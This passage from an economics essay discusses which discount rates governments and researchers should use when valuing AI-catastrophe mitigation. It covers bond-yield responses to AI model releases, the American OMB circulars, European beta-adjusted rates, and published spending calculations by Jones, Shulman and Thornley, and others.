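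A simplified case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose γ is 2 and δ is 1 percent. If wage earners expect their consumption to shrink by 0.5 percent a year, the Ramsey rule implies that they will save at a return of 1 − 2 × 0.5, or zero percent. If the owners of AI companies expect their consumption to grow by 11 percent a year, they need a return of 1 + 2 × 11, or 23 percent, to postpone any of it. The owners would like to borrow from the wage earners at zero percent, so the gap lasts only if something prevents this, such as borrowing limits.

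This simplified case has no uncertainty, so none of the 23-point gap is a reward for risk, and multiplying it by a project's beta would make no sense. The discount rate would be close to zero for a project that protects wage earners and 23 percent for one that protects owners, whatever happens to total consumption. Maresca's full model includes risk, but the same caution applies to any part of his premium that comes from the division between the two groups.

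With a gap of 20 points, the choice of rate would also matter for near-term dangers. Over ten years, discounting at 20 percent instead of zero divides the present value of a benefit by 7.4. At historical returns, using the equity rate instead of the safe rate divides it by 1.8.

In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI raises interest rates. The model allocates AI labour to households in proportion to their wealth. Growth rises to 30 percent a year once AI arrives, and interest rates settle at about 35 percent. AI's effect on the safe rate therefore depends on how its gains reach the people who hold safe assets, which we cannot learn from past returns.

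### Bond yields when companies release AI models

To find evidence of what investors expect, Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. They chose bonds because the price of a safe bond depends only on the stochastic discount factor, while a share price also depends on the company's expected profits.

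Yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds showed a similar pattern, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Many other events moved bond prices during those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the result. They repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years, and corrected for having tested many maturities. Chance would produce such a large change about 4 percent of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time with 30 days on either side. When they instead shifted the record of yields forwards and backwards in time, the figures were 8 percent for the shorter window and 15 percent for the longer one.

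The pattern is clearer when Andrews and Farboodi separate good news about AI progress from bad. For 17 of the releases, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for artificial general intelligence closer, and for the other 13 they moved it further away. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases for which the date moved closer. Chance would produce that result less than 1 percent of the time in the shorter window and 4 percent of the time in the longer one. Leaving out any three releases did not change the direction of the result, nor did controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

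This is good evidence that AI news affects the safe rate. But yields fell, while the simple argument about growth predicts that faster AI progress should raise them.

In a model where one average consumer represents everyone, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth, are more uncertain about growth, or think extreme outcomes are less likely. Andrews and Farboodi find that uncertainty explains little. To explain the fall in yields with a γ of 2, the average AI release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points respectively. It is hard to believe that three years of AI progress persuaded investors to lower their growth forecasts by 1.5 points.

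*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of the study, shows that economists cannot use asset prices to distinguish between the extreme outcomes, extinction and extreme abundance. But a change in the probability of these outcomes can't be the only cause of the lower yields, because the relative prices of longer-maturity ordinary and inflation-protected bonds also changed.

Another reading comes from Maresca's model, in which good news about AI is bad for bondholders. Ricardo Caballero suggests instead that AI makes wealthy people richer and that they save much of the gain, which increases demand for safe assets. Bondholders need not be getting poorer in his account. Investors may also fear an AI disaster that leaves people poor but assets intact, as in Chen's model. That fear would raise bond prices.

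Howard Kung and his co-authors propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The evidence for this is weaker, because the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the releases. None of these explanations easily explains why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even those releases conveyed some good news. Forecasters' average estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly around those releases too.

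A yield decline can't reveal the beta of mitigation because very different changes in belief produce the same decline. With a γ of 2, any of the following would lower the yield on a ten-year bond by about 0.1 points:

- Investors expect consumption to grow by 0.05 points a year less.
- They think the chance of extinction within ten years is 1 percentage point lower.
- They think the chance of a disaster that leaves consumption 40 percent lower in ten years is 0.6 points higher.

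Slower growth doesn't show whether AI disasters would happen in rich futures or poor ones. A lower risk of extinction means less danger, but it doesn't show how that danger varies with growth. A higher chance of a 40 percent loss would make relief after the disaster more valuable, and that relief might well have a negative beta. The bond price averages over all these futures, whereas beta depends on which of them mitigation would help most.

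Share prices do not solve the problem. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which supplies chips to many AI companies, moved consistently around the releases. Even a clear movement would mainly have reflected expected profits rather than the benefit of preventing a disaster. To estimate beta from markets, an economist would need the price of an asset that pays out in the same circumstances in which mitigation has benefits, such as insurance against a large AI accident, and a forecast of its average payout. The difference between the asset's expected return and the return on a safe bond of the same maturity would show how much investors value a payment in that disaster.

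## Rates used by governments and in published AI risk calculations

Governments have to choose discount rates without such a price. The United States currently uses 3 and 7 percent for regulations and 7 percent for public investment, regardless of a project's beta, while France adds a premium that depends on beta. Most published calculations about AI risk discount wellbeing instead of money, so their rates are lower than the equivalent rates for money.

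### What American agencies have to use

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the American rules on discounting in two circulars. Circular A-4 covers regulations, such as a rule that companies must test AI models before releasing them. Circular A-94 covers public investment and other federal programmes, such as research on controlling AI systems.

OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) sets a base rate of 7 percent after inflation. OMB chose this rate because it approximated the pretax return on an average private investment, and public projects displace some private investment. The rate matches the historical return on shares, but it reflects what the money would have produced elsewhere rather than the risk of the benefit itself, which is what beta measures. A petroleum reserve and a motorway therefore get the same rate, even though only the reserve acts as insurance.

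OMB recognized that a project's correlation with national income can matter much more than how variable its outcome is. But it generally advised agencies not to change the discount rate for the risks of particular projects, and suggested using certainty equivalents in some cases.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 has two discount rates. According to Gollier, OMB justified 3 percent as the real return on long-term government debt and 7 percent as the average pretax return on private capital, without explaining which should take precedence. The earlier $1 million project has an expected benefit of $1.5 million in ten years, which is worth about $1.11 million today at 3 percent and $0.74 million at 7 percent, so the project passes only at the lower rate. Gollier adds that the Trump administration used the freedom to choose between the rates to discount climate damage at 7 percent, which greatly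 reduced the official price of carbon.

The president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA 2017) argued that the lower rate should be at most 2 percent, because real interest rates had fallen around the world, and that the upper rate should probably come down too. In November 2023 OMB revised both circulars. The new Circular A-4 dropped the 7 percent rate and replaced the 3 percent rate with 2 percent, with gradually lower rates for effects after 2079.

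The new Circular A-94 came much closer to the consumption-based model. OMB's *Appendix D* (2023) derived a risk-free rate of 2.0 percent from thirty years of yields on ten-year Treasury debt. OMB put the market's risk premium at 2.5 points, after removing the effect of corporate borrowing. It multiplied this by 0.45, its estimate of how strongly the benefits of government investment move with the market, and added the resulting 1.1 points to the risk-free rate to get a default rate of 3.1 percent. Agencies that had already converted their benefits to certainty equivalents used 2.0 percent to avoid counting the same risk twice.

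An agency could also ask OMB to approve a different premium. OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (2023) cites pandemic preparation as a possible case for a negative premium, because the benefits could be larger when people are worse off. With OMB's numbers, a project with a beta of −1 would have had a discount rate of 2.0 percent minus 2.5 percent, or −0.5 percent. Emergency supplies for use after an AI disaster could have qualified for a negative premium for the same reason.

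OMB's treatment of regulations is less convincing. It argued in a footnote that regulations rarely need a risk premium, partly because the value of reducing deaths is not highly correlated with good or bad times. But if the value of a life rises in proportion to income, a rule that saves a fixed number of lives has a beta of about 1.

The revisions lasted less than a year and a half. The White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required OMB to bring back the 2003 version of Circular A-4. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version of Circular A-94 on 8 April.

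| Type of analysis | Before the revisions | 2023 revisions | In force now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation (A-4) | 3% and 7% | 2% | 3% and 7% |
| Public investment (A-94) | 7% | 3.1%, or 2% for certainty equivalents | 7% |
| Cost-effectiveness and leases (A-94) | Treasury rates | Treasury rates | Treasury rates, 1.1% to 2.0% in 2026 |

The Treasury rates in the last row run from 1.1 percent for three years to 2.0 percent for thirty years, after inflation (OMB 2026). They are for comparing the costs of different ways to reach a goal, or for deciding whether to lease or buy, and OMB excludes regulation and public investment. They are easy to mistake for the general American discount rate because OMB publishes new ones every year. Officials would use 7 percent to decide whether a government laboratory for testing AI models was worth building and, once the government had decided to build it,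 2 percent or less to compare designs.

OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations, also uses the higher rate in its accounts of the current deregulation programme. Its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* converts all costs to 2024 values at 7 percent, so an ongoing cost of $200 million that begins in 2026 counts as $175 million.

### Countries that adjust for beta

According to Gollier, France is the only country that requires evaluators of public investments to adjust the discount rate for each project's beta. They use a risk-free rate of 1.2 percent plus a risk premium of 2 percentage points multiplied by beta. For distant benefits, the risk-free rate is lower and the premium is higher. The United Kingdom has used a single official rate of 3.5 percent since 2003, which it derives from the Ramsey rule.

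The table compares the two systems for an expected benefit of 1 that arrives in thirty years, using the French rates for shorter periods.

| Beta of the benefit | French rate | Present value, France | British rate | Present value, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.8% | 1.27 | 3.5% | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.70 | 3.5% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.38 | 3.5% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.21 | 3.5% | 0.35 |

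The two rates are equal at a beta of 1.15. At lower betas, a future benefit is worth more under the French rule, and a project that acts as insurance, with a beta of −1, is worth 3.6 times as much. But the French rule probably undervalues relief after a severe AI disaster, because a linear risk premium is a poor guide in such cases.

Other governments have varied the rate with a project's risk. The Netherlands has a general rate of 2.25 percent, with 1.6 percent for costs that hardly depend on how much people use a project and 2.9 percent for benefits that depend strongly on use and on the state of the economy. From 1997 to 2012, Norway used rates between 3.5 and 8 percent, depending on a project's beta. It dropped this system after an official report warned that interest groups could influence the result through their choice of assumptions and recommended 4 percent for all projects. Gollier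 has heard that industries with high betas in France have lobbied to bring back a single rate.

The Norwegian objection applies strongly to AI mitigation. Nobody can check an estimate of a mitigation programme's beta against past data, so an agency seeking money for a favourite programme could describe it as insurance. A few fixed categories, as in the Netherlands, would leave less room for this than a separate beta for every project. A government could also reserve the lowest rate for programmes that help only after a disaster.

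Moore and Vining (2018) accept that analysts should convert risky benefits to certainty equivalents, but say the effect of systematic risk is usually too small to matter. That is true in the standard model, where the risk premium is about a third of a percentage point, but not if the premium is as large as the 2 or 2.5 points that the French and American governments have used, let alone the historical 6 points.

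### What a single rate costs

Gollier estimates that using one rate for every project reduces wellbeing as much as a permanent 15 to 45 percent cut in consumption. In his model, identical people who live forever divide the economy's capital among projects with different average returns and betas. With γ at 3, a 1.7 percent annual chance of an economic catastrophe allows the model to match a risk-free rate of about 0.9 percent and a premium of 2.2 percentage points on a claim to the whole economy. The best policy in the model is to accept a project if its expected return is above 0.86 percent plus 2.22 percentage points times its beta.

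If everyone uses the average cost of capital, 3.06 percent, for every project, they accept too many projects that do badly when the economy does badly and reject safer ones with slightly lower average returns. Consumption grows faster on average but becomes more volatile, and people are as badly off as if they had permanently lost 15 percent of their consumption.

The 45 percent loss arises when everyone uses the risk-free rate. More projects then look worthwhile than the economy can pay for, and Gollier assumes a random 60 percent of them go ahead. He estimates a loss of around 20 percent from using the 3.1 percent rate in the 2023 American guidance.

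These estimates are for an economy that misallocates all its capital, private as well as public. Governments make only some of a country's investment decisions, so a better public discount rate would recover much less. The loss also depends on how much betas vary. An investor who makes the mistake while everyone else behaves sensibly loses 27 percent, or 50 percent if the betas of available projects are twice as spread out. Other changes to the model give losses between 9 and 25 percent.

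Gollier's model has little to do with insurance against distant disasters, because each project pays off after one year and only about 2 percent of the available projects have a negative beta. The model supports adjusting rates for beta in general, but it does not show how much a government would gain by valuing AI mitigation correctly.

### Valuing lives at the official rate

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the American guidance to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together. They consider a ten-year package of measures costing $400 billion and assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each.

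They then discount at 7 percent, the highest rate recommended to agencies, and assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets the benefit ten years later. At that rate, the benefit is worth $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. At 1 percent, it would be worth about $1.15 trillion. The package would fail the test only if the rate exceeded 12 percent.

The assumed reduction in risk matters more than the discount rate. The package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points at a 7 percent rate, or about 0.035 points at 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic than 0.1, and using the higher figure would multiply the benefit by five. But they have no data for estimating any of these numbers. They argue mainly that 0.1 points is a modest assumption, because it means the measures would prevent a catastrophe in one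 world out of a thousand.

The discount rate can still decide the result if one assigns life a lower dollar value. Shulman and Thornley also use $100,000 for each year of healthy life, and get a benefit of $412 billion at 7 percent. That calculation discounts the ten-year wait but not the roughly 44 years that each person saved would then have left. If one discounts those years too, the benefit is about $130 billion at 7 percent and about $590 billion at 1 percent. The package's benefit would then exceed its cost at the safe return but not at the return on shares. The calculation based on $7 million per life avoids this problem, because the value of a statistical life already includes the discounting of those remaining years.

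Neither version models a correlation between the benefit and consumption. Each life has the same dollar value whether the economy grows quickly or slowly, so the implied beta is 0, and the safe return would be the correct rate under the consumption-based model. Shulman and Thornley's 7 percent rate makes their case harder to prove, which strengthens the conclusion that the package is worthwhile. However, it would be a mistake to use that rate to find the best level of spending.

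### Rates on wellbeing

A discount rate on wellbeing leaves out the part of a market return that reflects growth. Under the Ramsey rule, with a γ of 2 and growth of 2 percent, discounting wellbeing at 1 percent is equivalent to discounting consumption at 5 percent. The table compares the published calculations on this basis.

| Calculation | Rate used | Applies to | Equivalent rate on consumption | Correlation with consumption |
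|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | 2%, including a 1% risk of death | Wellbeing | 6%, near the historical return on shares | Risk and growth come together, but growth is certain |
| Jones, on spending | 1% | Wellbeing | 5%, near the current forecast for shares | None |
| Growiec and Prettner | 0.2% to 5% | Wellbeing | 4.2% to 9%, from near the forecast for shares to above their historical return | Growth differs between scenarios |
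| Shulman and Thornley | 7% | Money | 7%, the historical return on shares | None |

The extinction risk that Jones would accept in return for growth of 10 percent instead of 2 percent depends little on the discount rate. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, with γ of 2, the value of a future in which consumption grows at rate g is

V(g) = ū/d − 1/(d + g)

where d is the discount rate on wellbeing and ū, the ceiling on yearly wellbeing, is 7. The largest acceptable risk is 1 − V(0.02)/V(0.10). This gives Jones's answer of 4.9 percent when d is 2 percent. At 1 percent, the acceptable risk is 3.5 percent, and at 7 percent it is 5.6 percent.

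The answer changes so little because the gain from growth and the loss from extinction both lie in the future, so a higher rate shrinks both. It shrinks the loss somewhat more, which makes the gamble look slightly better. Faster growth helps mainly in the first few decades, before people approach the ceiling on wellbeing, while extinction also destroys all the years after that.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner compare total wellbeing across several scenarios for advanced AI. They conclude that even a small probability of extinction justifies large spending on safety, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop such AI. Their discount rates range widely, from 0.2 to 5 percent. Wellbeing a century from now has a weight of 0.82 at the lowest rate and 0.007 at the highest. If wellbeing stayed constant forever, the whole future would be worth 500 times this year's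 wellbeing at the lowest rate and 20 times at the highest.

All these calculations are about people dying. They don't include the value of the goods that mitigation would save for impoverished survivors, so they don't capture the negative beta that spending against a survivable catastrophe might have.

### Jones's spending calculation at 1 and 7 percent

Jones calculates what share of GDP society should spend each year to reduce a single extinction risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He counts only the lives of the people who pay.

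The best share, x, solves

e^(ax) = a × m × R × V × (1 − x)²

In this equation, a measures how effective spending is, m is the share of the risk that spending can remove, R is the risk without any spending, and V is the discounted value of a life, measured in years of consumption. As spending rises, the left side grows because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The last term on the right shrinks because each further cut in consumption hurts people more. In the baseline, a is 6.93, m is 0.5, R is 0.01 and V is 122, so the equation becomes e^(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − x)². The solution is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

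This is about four times what the United States gave up in economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which Jones puts at nearly 4 percent of GDP for a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In his 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation of the same size as the present one raises the baseline answer to 29.5 percent.

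The discount rate enters the equation only through V. The table gives solutions to the same equation at the historical and current returns, for dangers at different times in the future. As in Jones's calculations, people have fewer years left to lose when the danger comes later.

| Years until the danger | 1% | 3% | 4.6% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 13.7% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
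| 20 | 10.2% | 7.8% | 5.8% | 3.0% |

Raising the discount rate from 1 to 7 percent cuts the best level of spending by about 40 percent if the danger is ten years away and by about 70 percent if it is twenty. But spending remains worthwhile in every case. At ten years, the best level of spending falls to zero only if the extinction risk is below about 0.24 percent at the lower discount rate or 0.42 percent at the higher one. At twenty years, these thresholds are about 0.2 and 0.6 percent.

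The discount rate matters more when the case for spending is weak. If the extinction risk is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent and the danger is ten years away, the best share of GDP to spend is 8.3 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent but 1.9 percent at a rate of 7 percent.

The table also exaggerates the difference between safe and equity returns, because it applies both directly to wellbeing. If δ is instead set to the value implied by each historical return (3 percent for shares and −3 percent for safe debt), and a whole remaining life is still valued at 180 times yearly consumption, optimal spending against a danger ten years away is 15.0 percent of GDP using the return on shares and 18.2 percent using the safe return. For a danger twenty years away, it is 9.3 and 13.0 percent. By comparison, halving the extinction risk in Jones's baseline lowers optimal spending from 15.8 to 8.3 percent,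 and assuming that spending a year's GDP removes a fifth of the preventable risk instead of half lowers it to 7.2 percent.
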